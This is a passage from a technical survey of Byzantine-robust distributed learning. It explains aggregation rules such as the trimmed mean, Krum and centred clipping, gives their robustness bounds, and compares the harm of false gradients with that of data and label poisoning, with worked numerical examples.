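The *trimmed mean* also works parameter by parameter. It drops the f largest and f smallest numbers and averages the rest. With f = 1, it drops −50 and 1.2, and the other four numbers average 0.95. It drops the 1.2, even though an honest worker sent it, because a false number could be at either end.

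The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all n vectors. Because the distances are not squared, a faraway vector pulls on this point no harder than a nearby one. For single numbers this is the ordinary median, so the result is again 0.95. For longer vectors it can differ from the coordinate-wise median. If three workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which resembles none of them, and the geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). No formula gives the geometric median directly, so the server must approximate it in several steps.

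*Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, outputs one of the workers' own vectors:

1. For each vector, find the n − f vectors nearest to it, counting the vector itself.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. The sum is the vector's score.
3. Output the vector with the lowest score.

In the example, each vector has five neighbours. The score of 1.0 is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.10. The scores of 0.9 and 1.1 are 0.15, those of 0.8 and 1.2 are 0.30, and that of −50 is above 10,000, so Krum picks 1.0. It also picks 1.0 against the two liars who sent −59 and −9, because every score leaves out the f most distant vectors. (This is the version that later proofs use. The original counted only the n − f − 2 nearest other vectors, which leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tied here, and its guarantee needed n > 2f + 2.)

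Krum uses only one worker's gradient, while *MultiKrum* averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. With m = n − f = 5, it averages the five honest gradients and returns 1.0.

Another rule, *minimum-diameter averaging*, searches all groups of n − f vectors for the most tightly packed one and averages the vectors in it. With 100 workers and ten liars, there are about 17 trillion such groups, whereas Krum only compares 4,950 pairs of vectors.

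*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) introduces *centred clipping*. The server shortens each worker's deviation from the previous round's update to at most τ, then averages the resulting updates. If the previous update was 1.0 and τ is 0.3, a worker's update of −50 counts as 0.7, and the new update is 0.95.

A liar can also send 0.7 in the first place:

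| Rule | Liar sends −50 | Liar sends 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −7.5 | 0.95 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Geometric median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Centred clipping | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.9 or 1.0 (tie) |
| MultiKrum, m = 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 or 1.0 (tie) |

Nothing marks 0.7 as a lie, since it continues the honest series. The medians and the trimmed mean return the same value as before, because how low the lie is doesn't affect them. Krum and MultiKrum do worse against the plausible lie than against the absurd one. If the liar sends 0.75 instead, the ties disappear, Krum picks 0.9, and MultiKrum keeps the lie, drops the honest 1.2 and returns 0.91. The lie still moves the result by at most 0.1, whereas −50 moved the average by 8.5.

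### How close a rule can get

The robustness coefficient κ turns "bounded harm" into a number. For a rule F and a group S of n − f honest workers, it is the largest possible value of

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² / (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over S)

where x̄ is the average of the honest vectors. In the example, the honest variance is 0.02. A median of 0.95 has a squared error of 0.0025, which gives a ratio of 0.125, and if Krum picks 0.9 the ratio is 0.5. The coefficient covers all possible inputs, so any single example only shows that κ is at least that large.

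*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof that κ is at least f/(n − 2f). Suppose n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1.

- If the ones are the lies, the honest workers agree perfectly. Their variance is zero, so any rule with a finite κ must output exactly 0.
- If f of the zeros are the lies, the honest vectors are n − 2f zeros and f ones. Their average is f/(n − f) and their variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The server has received the same numbers as before, so it again outputs 0. The squared error is f²/(n − f)², and dividing it by the variance gives f/(n − 2f).

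As f approaches n/2, this bound grows without limit. At exactly half, there are as many zeros as ones, and by the same argument the rule would have to output both 0 and 1, which is impossible. The rule can therefore tolerate lying workers only if they make up fewer than half of the total. The limit for the generals was a third because they had no trusted server.

Many practitioners prefer MultiKrum to Krum, but nobody had proved that its κ was finite until Bareilles and colleagues did so in 2026. A vector with a low score must be near the honest average, because at least n − 2f of its n − f neighbours are honest. MultiKrum selects the m vectors with the lowest scores, so even a false vector among them must be close to that average. At most f of the selected vectors are false, so a larger m also dilutes them. When few workers lie, the bound is better than Krum's once m exceeds about 17% of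 the workers. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) had already proved a bound for a modified MultiKrum, but relative to the largest distance between two honest vectors rather than their variance.

For 100 workers and ten liars, the formulas in the two papers give these limits:

| Rule | κ is at least | κ is at most |
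|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.125 | 0.84 |
| MultiKrum, m = 90 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.125 | 5.1 |
| Geometric median | 0.125 | 5.1 |
| Krum | 1.2 | 6.6 |

The trimmed mean has a better worst case than Krum, because its κ is at most 0.84 and Krum's is at least 1.2. These bounds do not prove the same for MultiKrum, because its range for κ overlaps Krum's.

### From one round to a whole run

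To extend a one-round bound to a whole run, the proofs assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. Let g be the gradient of the honest workers' average loss and R the update that the server computes. With a learning rate of 1/L, one step changes this loss by at most

(‖R − g‖² − ‖g‖²) / 2L

The loss therefore falls whenever the error in the update is smaller than the gradient. The robustness coefficient limits the squared error to κζ², where ζ² is the largest possible variance of the honest gradients, so every step lowers the loss as long as the gradient is longer than √κ · ζ. Since the loss cannot fall forever, the gradient must eventually shrink to about this length, and from then on the lying workers can prevent further progress.

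Allouah and colleagues' theorem makes this precise. After T rounds, training has found a model whose squared gradient is at most

4κζ² + 4L(initial loss − lowest possible loss) / T

The part with T goes to zero as training goes on, but 4κζ² remains. The factor of 4 arises because the server has no access to g and has to keep the model from the round with the smallest R.

If κ is 2.6, as it may be for MultiKrum, the remaining gradient can be 3.2 times as long as ζ, which is a weak guarantee unless the honest workers nearly agree. If they agree perfectly, ζ is zero and the liars cannot stop training from reaching a point where the honest loss is flat. The model at that point may still be poor, but proofs about training neural networks without liars usually have the same limitation. No method can guarantee a remainder smaller than roughly (f/n)ζ², because a server cannot always tell a liar from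 an honest worker with unusual data.

### Small lies that add up

The theorem assumes that honest workers compute each gradient from all their data. In practice they use a small random sample, so their gradients differ by chance even if their data come from the same source. A false gradient that differs from the honest ones by about as much as they differ from each other will pass any of the rules above.

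One such lie does little harm, but a worker can lie in the same direction every round. Suppose each update has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 and a constant bias of 0.1. After 10,000 rounds, the random errors mostly cancel and add up to about 100, but the biases add up to 1,000.

Gradients normally counteract such a drift, and they do so more strongly when the curvature μ of the loss is larger. For example, a model with one parameter θ and a loss of μθ²/2 has gradient μθ and its best value at θ = 0. If lying workers bias every update by b, training settles at θ = b/μ, where the gradient balances the bias. With b = 0.1, training settles at θ = 0.1 if μ is 1, but at θ = 10 if μ is 0.01.

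Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every method that ignores which worker sent which vector in earlier rounds, including all the rules above. However long training lasts, liars can keep the loss above its minimum by an amount of order δσ²/μ, where δ is the share of liars and σ² the variance of the honest sampling noise.

The remedy is *worker momentum*. Each worker sends a running average of its own gradients instead of the latest one:

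mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ

With β = 0.9 the average covers roughly the last ten gradients, and Karimireddy and colleagues estimate that the variance of the honest noise falls about tenfold. A bias that points the same way in every round does not shrink, so it stands out more against the honest vectors. Because κ measures the error relative to the honest spread, reducing the spread also reduces the harm that lying workers can do. The workers have to do the averaging themselves, because if the server smooths its updates after combining the vectors, the false vectors have already affected those updates.

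In experiments published in 2021, El-Mhamdi and others found that momentum helped several rules withstand two attacks, which Farhadkhani and colleagues credit as the first evidence of its benefit. Karimireddy and colleagues then proved that momentum works with centred clipping if no more than about a tenth of the workers lie. Farhadkhani and colleagues extended the result to any f below n/2 and to other rules, including the medians and the trimmed mean. Their proof has to account for the running average lagging behind the current model, because it includes gradients from older versions.

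Momentum works only if the same workers lie throughout. If a different set of workers can lie in each round, the lower bound applies to every method. Workers also need a history to average, and the phones that trained Google's Japanese keyboard model had hardly any, because each took part in little more than two rounds.

### Honest workers who differ

Honest gradients also differ because workers hold different data, which researchers call heterogeneity. They measure it by ζ, where ζ² is an upper bound on the average squared distance between each honest worker's gradient on all its data and the mean of these gradients. The bound must hold for every model. Larger samples and momentum reduce the sampling noise σ but not ζ, because a hospital that treats only children will have different gradients from other hospitals however many records it uses.

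High heterogeneity can make robust rules fail even when nobody lies. Suppose six honest workers send +1 and five send −1. Their average is 0.09, but Krum and both medians return +1, as if the five did not exist. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, observed the same effect in training. Twenty honest workers learned to recognise handwritten digits from a dataset in which some digits were much rarer than others. When every worker had a similar mix of digits, all the rules reached at least 97.7% accuracy. When the workers had different digits, the results were:

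| Rule | Accuracy without any liars |
|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% |
| Krum | 89.9% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% |

Models trained with the three worst rules learned only the two or three most common digits. Lying workers can make this worse by copying one honest worker in every round, which gives that worker's data too much weight.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose *bucketing* as a remedy. The server shuffles the n vectors, puts them into groups of s, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. Averaging reduces the variance by a factor of s, so the group averages resemble one another more than the single vectors do. But one lying worker can corrupt its whole group's average. With 20 workers, two of them lying, groups of four give five averages, of which up to two may be false, so the share of false vectors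 can rise from 10% to 40%. With groups of five, two of the four averages could be false, and no rule can guarantee anything when half its inputs are false.

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing's guarantee holds only on average, because it depends on a random shuffle. Their alternative, *nearest-neighbour mixing*, is deterministic. The server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, counting itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the example with the lie of −50, each honest gradient is replaced by the average of the five honest gradients, which is 1.0. The lie becomes −9.24. The median of the six new numbers is 1.0, compared with 0.95 without mixing.

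If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing gives it a new coefficient of at most

8f(κ + 1) / (n − f)

With one liar among 100 workers, mixing lowers the bound for the median from 4.1 to 0.41. With ten liars, the bound with mixing is 5.4, slightly worse than the 5.1 already proved without it. Mixing therefore improves the proved bound only when liars are rare.

The gain was larger in simulations. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 workers who had very different data, four of whom lied, and recorded each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Krum's was 10%, no better than guessing, and rose to 36% with bucketing and 70% with nearest-neighbour mixing. The trimmed mean's rose from 27% to 79% with mixing, even though its κ is already of the best possible order without it. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an analysis of average cases, rather than worst cases, would explain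 the improvement. However, mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy against one of the attacks from 92% to 81%.

### Training without a trusted server

Without a trusted server, the workers send their vectors to one another, and each combines what it receives. A lying worker can then send different vectors to different workers, which makes the honest workers' models drift apart. This drift is harmful with neural networks because the average of two good models may be a bad model, and a gradient computed for one model may be useless for another.

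The workers could run a protocol like the generals' to agree on exactly the same vectors. But Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* that this takes f + 1 rounds of messages for every training round, where f is the maximum number of liars. With up to ten liars, that is 11 rounds. If messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, exact agreement is impossible.

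Approximate agreement requires only that the honest workers end up close together. The standard method for vectors also keeps the result inside the convex hull of the honest vectors. For vectors with two or more coordinates, this requires f < n/(d + 1), where f is the number of liars, n is the number of workers and d is the number of coordinates. For a model with a million parameters, tolerating one liar would take more than a million workers.

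In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) replace this with a weaker goal called *averaging agreement*. The honest workers must be able to bring their vectors arbitrarily close together while moving the average of those vectors by at most a constant C times the largest initial distance between any two of them. The paper proves that this task is equivalent to learning together without a server. A method for either yields a method for the other with essentially the same constant, so any limit on agreement also applies to learning.

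They offer two methods, both of which work even if messages arrive late:

- **Trimmed mean with reliable broadcast.** The broadcast protocol prevents a liar from sending different vectors to different workers. The method needs n ≥ 3f + 1, which is the best possible and the same number as in the generals problem. In their tests it slowed training by more than a factor of ten.
- **Minimum-diameter averaging.** This needs n ≥ 6f + 1, but it stays closer to the honest average when liars are few. It slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7 when the workers had similar data, and by almost three times as much when they did not.

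With 100 workers, the broadcast method tolerates 33 liars and minimum-diameter averaging tolerates 16. Cambus and colleagues propose a third method, which discards extreme values in each coordinate and picks a point in the box that remains. They prove that its error is at most 2√d times the smallest error that any method could guarantee, where d is the number of parameters. For a million parameters that factor is 2,000, so the bound is weak for large models.

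All these methods need every worker to exchange messages with every other. In *gossip* training, workers communicate only with a few neighbours, and information spreads from one to the next, so the liars' position in the network matters. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, compare b, the largest number of lying neighbours that any honest worker has, with the *algebraic connectivity* of the honest network, which is low if the network is easy to cut into separate parts. A general guarantee is possible only if the connectivity is at least about 2b.

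If every worker is connected to every other, the connectivity equals the number of honest workers, n − f, and b equals f. The condition becomes 2f ≤ n − f, so at most a third of the workers can be lying, which is the familiar limit. The paper's practical rule requires a connectivity of at least 4b, which lowers the limit to a fifth in this fully connected case. Twenty honest workers in a ring have a connectivity of only about 0.1, so the guarantee does not cover even one lying neighbour.

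Gossip also lets in more bias, because it needs several steps to remove the disagreement that a server can remove in one, and liars can add a little bias at each step. Gaucher and colleagues show that repeated steps always bring the honest workers closer together, but the point they converge on may be so far from their original average that the total error is larger than before they communicated.

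He and colleagues proposed an earlier method in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022), in which each worker shortens its neighbours' deviations from its own model before averaging them. In their proof, the share of liars the method can tolerate shrinks with the square of a connectivity measure and never exceeds 1/32, or about 3%. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) objects that the method requires knowing which workers are honest, and the workers don't have that information.

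### What the guarantees leave out

Every guarantee depends on a limit on the number of liars, and the trimmed mean, Krum, MultiKrum and nearest-neighbour mixing all need that limit, f, as a setting. Suppose the server in the six-worker example assumes one liar, but a second worker also sends −50 instead of the honest 0.8. The trimmed mean drops one −50 and the 1.2, and averages the remaining four numbers to −11.75. Setting f too high is safer than setting it too low, but it discards more honest numbers. With f = 2, the trimmed mean would keep only two of the six numbers.

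The guarantees also weaken as honest workers disagree more. The proofs assume that ζ is finite for every model that training might pass through, but they don't establish how large it is in a real system, and a large ζ can make the bound meaningless. However, if a single model can fit every honest worker's data, their gradients all shrink as training approaches it, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the optimum despite the lying workers.

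The proofs limit how far the update can be from the honest average, but not the effect of a small deviation. With a κ of 2.6, lying workers may be able to shift each update by up to 1.6 times the honest spread, in a direction they choose. That may be enough to plant a backdoor, a problem that both papers by Karimireddy and colleagues leave open.

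## Proofs comparing false gradients with false data

The guarantees for distributed training cover workers that send arbitrary vectors. Many attackers can only change data, for instance by posting fake reviews or marking spam as "not spam". If these attackers are much weaker than those who can send any vector, defending against arbitrary vectors may be excessive, because robust rules also discard information from honest workers.

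How much weaker attackers are when they can falsify only data, and not gradients, depends on what they can change, when they have to commit to it, and how the damage is measured. In proofs published between 2022 and 2026, the results range from no weaker at all to so weak that the plain average can be the best defence.

### Turning a false gradient into a dataset

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, study personalised federated learning, in which every user has a personal model alongside a shared global one. An autocomplete system, for example, might learn common phrases from everyone and adapt to each person's vocabulary. Training minimises the sum over all users of

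(loss of θᵢ on user i's data) + λ‖ρ − θᵢ‖²

Here θᵢ is user i's personal model, ρ is the global model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on the difference between them. If λ is very large, all the models coincide, and the setup becomes ordinary federated learning. In each round, the server sends ρ to the users, and each user updates θᵢ and reports the gradient of the second term with respect to ρ, which is 2λ(ρ − θᵢ).

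An attacker can mount a gradient attack or poison their own data. The proof also uses a third option, a *model attack*, in which the attacker chooses a false personal model and correctly computes the gradients from it.

The main theorem concerns gradient attacks that converge, meaning the attacker's vectors approach a fixed value. If such an attack can bring the global model to some target, a poisoned dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker wants, and the converse also holds.

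The proof converts the false gradient into a false model, then the false model into false data. Suppose λ is 1, nine honest users have so much data that their one-parameter personal models stay at 0, and a tenth user wants the global model to be 1.

1. **Gradient.** When ρ is 1, each honest user reports 2(1 − 0) = 2, which makes 18 in total. The attacker can hold the model at 1 by sending −18 in every round.
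2. **Model.** A personal model θ would produce this gradient honestly if 2(1 − θ) = −18, so the attacker needs a personal model of 10.
3. **Data.** The attacker invents examples that fit a model of 10, such as an input of 1 with the answer 10 and an input of 2 with the answer 20. With enough of them, the system learns a personal model close to 10, and the global model ends up close to 1.

The last step assumes *local PAC\* learning*, where the asterisk indicates that the definition ignores computing time. Under this assumption, any user who supplies enough data consistent with some preferred model ends up with a personal model close to it, whatever the other users supply. Without this property, people with unusual habits would have little reason to take part. But it works equally well for an attacker who invents a preference.

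Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear regression and logistic regression, a simple method of classification, have this property. Their theorem also assumes a constant learning rate and convex losses. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Deep neural networks generally fall outside the theorem because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not what the network computes, so no single preferred model exists to recover. The theory still applies to someone who trains only the last layer of a network and keeps the earlier layers fixed, provided the attacker can create inputs that those layers turn into the required numbers.

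The attacker can calculate the sum of the other users' gradients without seeing any of them. The change in the global model from one round to the next, divided by the learning rate, gives the sum of everyone's gradients, and the attacker can subtract their own. In the paper's *counter-gradient attack*, the attacker assumes that the others' sum will be the same in the next round and chooses the vector that would then move the global model to the target.

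Farhadkhani and colleagues turned this attack into a dataset and tested it on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. Ten honest users each had 6,000 images, and the attacker wanted the model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, with every 9 classified as a 0. The attacker needed 2,000 poisoned examples, against 60,000 honest ones, to succeed. Some of the false images had pixel values that no real image could have. A version restricted to valid values also worked but needed many more examples.

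In linear regression, a single poisoned example is enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of users and its answer in proportion to the square of that number. In a large system, a simple outlier filter could therefore catch it. The attacker can avoid this by spreading the attack over many examples of ordinary size, but the number of examples needed also grows with the square of the number of users.

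Both attacks can fail despite the equivalence. If training penalises the plain distance λ‖ρ − θᵢ‖ instead of its square, no user can pull on the global model with a force greater than λ, however extreme their personal model is. In the example, nine honest users then keep the global model at 0 despite one attacker, much as a median would. The gradient attack is no stronger, because the server can reject any vector longer than λ as impossible. In the digit experiment, the counter-gradient attack failed when training used this penalty.

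### Outliers and minorities

An attacker can justify poisoned data more easily than a false gradient, because they can hand over the whole dataset and prove that every computation was correct. In content moderation, honest users disagree about which words are abusive, so an unusual dataset is not evidence of lying. Farhadkhani and colleagues warn that discarding such data as outliers may be unethical, because it can mean rejecting the views of minorities.

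Because of the equivalence, known limits on Byzantine learning also apply to learning from poisoned data. If f of n users are poisoners, no method can guarantee a global model closer to the average of the honest users' preferred models than f/(n − f) times the largest disagreement between two honest users. With two poisoners among ten users, that is a quarter of the largest disagreement. The guarantee is therefore weakest on controversial subjects, where people also have the strongest motives to manipulate the model.

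### The same order of loss from either attack

In 2024, Farhadkhani and colleagues compared the two threats in ordinary distributed training, where all workers share one model. They assume smooth losses that satisfy the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality*:

‖gradient‖² ≥ 2μ × (loss − lowest possible loss)

This means the gradient is zero only where the loss is at its minimum, so training cannot get stuck anywhere else. Some non-convex losses satisfy the inequality too.

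They measure harm by the excess loss, which is how far the honest workers' average loss ends up above its minimum. If f of the n workers have poisoned data, no method can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

(f/n) × (ζ²/μ)

Training with worker momentum and the trimmed mean achieves this order even if the f workers send arbitrary vectors. The extra freedom of a Byzantine worker therefore does not change the order of the best guarantee.

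The proof of the lower limit uses two training runs that look identical to the server. Each run has ten workers, up to two of them poisoned, and each worker's data is one number x repeated many times. The loss is (θ − x)²/2, so the best model is the average of the honest workers' numbers. Eight workers hold the number 0 and two hold the number 2.

- **Run 1:** the eight workers with 0 are honest, and the two with 2 have poisoned data. The best model is 0.
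- **Run 2:** the two workers with 2 are honest, and so are six of those with 0. The other two have poisoned data. The best model is 0.5.

Every worker computes correct gradients from the data it holds, so the server receives the same vectors in both runs and must produce the same model. That model is at least 0.25 away from at least one of 0 and 0.5, so its excess loss is at least 0.03 in one of the runs. No worker has to send a false vector or watch how training proceeds. If honest workers may differ more, the two numbers can be farther apart and the unavoidable loss grows.

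The trimmed mean discards both 2s and returns a model of 0. This is exactly right in run 1, but in run 2 it discards the values of two honest workers, and the model has an excess loss of 0.125. The ethical objection to discarding outliers thus has a mathematical counterpart, since the server cannot distinguish poisoners from an honest minority.

"The same order" allows large constant factors. In this example, the theorem for the trimmed mean with momentum guarantees only that the excess loss eventually falls below about 9, almost 300 times the lower limit. One attack could therefore still be much more harmful than the other in practice.

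Poisoned workers also slow training. When random sampling noise is the main obstacle, n honest workers can cut the number of rounds by a factor of n, because averaging their gradients reduces the noise. If f of the n workers are poisoned, the best possible reduction is of order n/(1 + f). With ten poisoned workers out of 100, that is a factor of about nine instead of 100.

The bound for Byzantine workers has the same form, except that the noise-related part has an extra factor, the condition number L/μ, which is large when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. The two speed results therefore match only if the condition number stays below some constant. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that the extra factor is unavoidable for losses of this kind.

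### A few bad workers or a little bad data everywhere

These results give no guarantee if every worker holds a few false examples, since all n workers then count as corrupt. To cover this case, Farhadkhani and colleagues let f workers have wholly poisoned data and also allow up to b false examples among the m on every other worker. The best guarantee for the excess loss is then of order

(f/n) × (ζ²/μ) + (b/m) × (σ²/μ)

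where σ² measures how much the gradients of single examples vary within one worker's data. The proof of the second part again uses two indistinguishable cases, this time with examples inside one dataset in place of workers.

Applying the trimmed mean twice achieves this order. Each worker computes a gradient for each of its examples and takes their trimmed mean, dropping b values at each end. The server then takes the trimmed mean of the workers' results. The guarantee holds even if the f corrupt workers send arbitrary vectors. The method takes a lot of computation for large models, because every worker must compute a separate gradient for every example in every round.

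If 1% of all examples are false, the formula gives an excess loss of order 0.01 × ζ²/μ when they fill 1% of the workers, and of order 0.01 × σ²/μ when they are spread evenly across all workers. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that concentrated poisoning is the stronger attack in practice, because workers' data often differ greatly. This follows from the formula only if ζ is larger than σ. Patients within one hospital may well differ more from each other than one hospital's average differs from another's, and then spreading the false examples evenly would allow the greater loss.

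This analysis covers only availability attacks. Farhadkhani and colleagues leave targeted attacks, which make the model fail on specific kinds of input, to future work.

### A gap on unseen data

A model's *generalisation error* is how much higher its loss is on new examples than on training examples from the same source. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2026) shows that Byzantine workers can increase this error more than workers with poisoned data can.

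The proof uses *uniform stability*. A training method is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one example in an honest dataset changes the final model's expected loss by at most ε on every input. Its expected generalisation error is then also at most ε, because a model that barely changes when one example is replaced cannot depend much on having seen that example.

The server in this analysis uses an aggregation rule called SMEA, which averages the n − f gradients that vary least in their most variable direction. For single numbers, these are simply the n − f numbers with the smallest variance. If the loss is convex and smooth and no gradient is longer than C, then after T rounds with learning rate γ, ε is at most

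- 2γC²T × (f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m)) with poisoned data
- 2γC²T × (√κ + 1/((n − f)m)) with Byzantine workers

The fraction containing m, the number of examples per worker, reflects the direct effect of the replaced example and would be there without any attack. The rest is due to misbehaviour. Here κ is similar to the robustness coefficient, but the spread among honest workers is measured only in the direction where it is largest. For SMEA, √κ is of order √(f/(n − f)) as long as f is not too close to n/2.

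The paper also constructs an attack, because an upper bound alone would not prove that Byzantine workers do more harm. Suppose there are 15 workers, five of them Byzantine, and every example has a fixed gradient between −1 and 1. Five honest workers hold only examples with gradient 1 and five hold only examples with gradient −1, so the honest average is 0. The Byzantine workers send 2. SMEA averages the set of ten numbers with the smallest variance. The ten honest numbers have a variance of 1, but the five 1s and five 2s have a variance of 0.25, so SMEA returns their average, 1.5.

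If one honest example with gradient 1 is replaced by one with gradient 0, that worker's average drops slightly below 1. The Byzantine workers, who can see every vector, respond to this change by sending an enormous number instead of 2. SMEA discards these values and averages the ten honest gradients, which gives almost 0. With a learning rate of 0.01, the parameter moves to −1.5 after 100 rounds with the original example and hardly moves with the replacement.

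Poisoned workers cannot send 2, because no example has a gradient above 1. They also choose their data before training starts, so they cannot react to the replaced example.

Replacing one example can still do some harm when the false data are fixed. Suppose three workers, one of them poisoned, have gradients of 0, −1 and 0.99. SMEA averages the closest two, 0 and 0.99, and returns about 0.5. If the first worker has ten examples and the gradient of one changes from 0 to −1, the worker's average gradient becomes −0.1. That is closer to −1 than to 0.99, so SMEA returns −0.55. In general, replacing one example can make SMEA swap up to f of the n − f workers it keeps, which explains the term f/(n − f).

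For 15 workers, the misbehaviour terms are as follows, leaving out constant factors:

| Misbehaving workers | Poisoned data, f/(n − f) | Byzantine workers, √(f/(n − 2f)) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 |

The ratio between the two columns can grow further with more workers, and it exceeds √n/2 as f approaches n/2. To show that the instability leads to errors on new data, the paper constructs a distribution for which the generalisation error is exactly the instability divided by 4(n − f). This proves that the gap can occur, but not that it is large on ordinary data.

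The trigger attack works only if at least a third of the workers are Byzantine, because there must be enough of them to replace one of the two honest camps. Below a third, there is an upper bound of order √(f/(n − f)) but no matching lower bound, so nobody knows whether an attack can reach it. With ten Byzantine workers out of 100, this bound is 0.33, compared with 0.11 for poisoned data.

In a simulation with 15 workers, a specially designed Byzantine attack caused clearly more generalisation error than the worst possible poisoning for every number of attackers from one to seven. When attackers make up less than a third of the workers, the difference might be a constant factor, or it might grow as their share shrinks. This range is probably the most relevant for large systems, where controlling a third of the workers would be very difficult.

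The result supports a defence based on cryptography. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a worker can prove that it computed its gradient from a dataset it committed to in advance, without revealing the data. A Byzantine worker could then attack only by poisoning its data, much as in Google's newer keyboard system. The server would still need a robust rule against false data.

### When only the labels are false

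The poisoners considered so far can invent inputs as well as labels. In a spam filter trained on an organisation's email, hostile users might only be able to mislabel the messages they receive. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that when attackers can only corrupt labels, the plain average can be as good as any aggregation rule.

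In softmax regression, a linear method that gives each class a probability, a false label can change a gradient only by a limited amount. An example's gradient for a class is the input multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the label's value for that class, which is 0 or 1. A false label can reverse the sign of this difference, but the difference always stays between −1 and 1. This limit does not apply when a model predicts unrestricted numbers, where a false label of a billion would produce an enormous gradient.

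Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest average. If f of the n workers are poisoned, and δ = f/n, the average over all workers differs from the honest average by at most δA. Training can then reduce the squared gradient norm of the honest loss to order δ²A². This bound remains finite even if most workers are poisoned.

The error of a robust rule depends instead on how much the honest workers disagree, because the rule may discard some of their gradients. Peng and colleagues measure this disagreement by ξ, the largest distance between any honest worker's gradient and the honest average. They prove that no method that treats all workers alike can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of δ² × min(A², ξ²). The plain average reaches this limit when ξ is about as large as A. In softmax regression, ξ is that large when each honest worker holds examples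 of only one class and no two share a class, provided the poisoned workers' inputs are of similar size.

The table gives the upper bounds in that situation, with A and ξ both set to 1 and constant factors left out. FABA is a robust rule that repeatedly removes the vector farthest from the current average.

| Rule | Order of the squared gradient | 1 in 10 poisoned | 3 in 10 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
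| Average | δ²ξ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In these formulas, the average has hardly any advantage over the trimmed mean or FABA when few workers are poisoned, but the advantage grows as more are poisoned. The formulas are upper bounds, so a robust rule may do better than its bound, and only experiments can show which rule works best on a given dataset.

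Peng and colleagues trained a softmax classifier of handwritten digits with ten workers, one of them poisoned. In one attack, the poisoned worker changed each label b to 9 − b, so that a 2 became a 7. In the other, it kept switching to whichever label the current model considered least likely. The results depended on how the digits were distributed:

- **Every worker had a similar mix of digits.** All the rules did well, but the average was visibly the worst.
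- **The mixes differed moderately.** FABA and LFighter, a rule designed specifically for false labels, were the best.
- **Each worker had only one digit.** The average was the best, although every rule did worse than the average without an attack.

In the last case, a rule that discards an honest worker also discards the only correct examples of a digit. The average also performed better with small neural networks when each worker had one class. Peng and colleagues also varied how much the workers' data differed and what share of labels the poisoned worker flipped. The average became the best choice as the data differed more or the poisoned worker flipped fewer labels. They recommend the average when workers' data differ greatly, or when false labels disturb the gradients no more than differences between honest workers do.

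### Poisoned neighbours

In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) extended their result to gossip training, which has no server. They compare two measures of contamination. The global rate is the share of poisoned participants in the whole network. The local rate is the largest share in any honest participant's neighbourhood, including that participant.

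If honest participants' data differ enough, the squared gradient that remains under a weighted average is proportional to the square of the global poisoning rate. Under the best robust rule of a broad class, it is proportional to the square of the local poisoning rate, because a robust rule is applied to one neighbourhood at a time, and poisoned participants may be much more common there than in the whole network. The weights in the average must give every participant the same total influence across the network, so that having many neighbours doesn't increase a poisoned participant's influence.

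Global and local poisoning rates can differ greatly in sparse networks. Suppose nine honest participants form a chain and one poisoned participant is linked to all of them, an arrangement called a fan. The global rate is one in ten. Each participant at an end of the chain has only one honest neighbour, so its neighbourhood, including itself, contains three participants, one of them poisoned, and the local rate is one in three. The convergence guarantee for robust rules does not cover this network because the honest participants are too loosely connected.

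In another arrangement, all ten participants form a line, and the poisoned one separates the honest participants into two groups. A robust rule that ignores the poisoned participant also cuts off communication between the groups. The weighted average lets information pass between them, because a participant with false labels still passes on models as the protocol requires.

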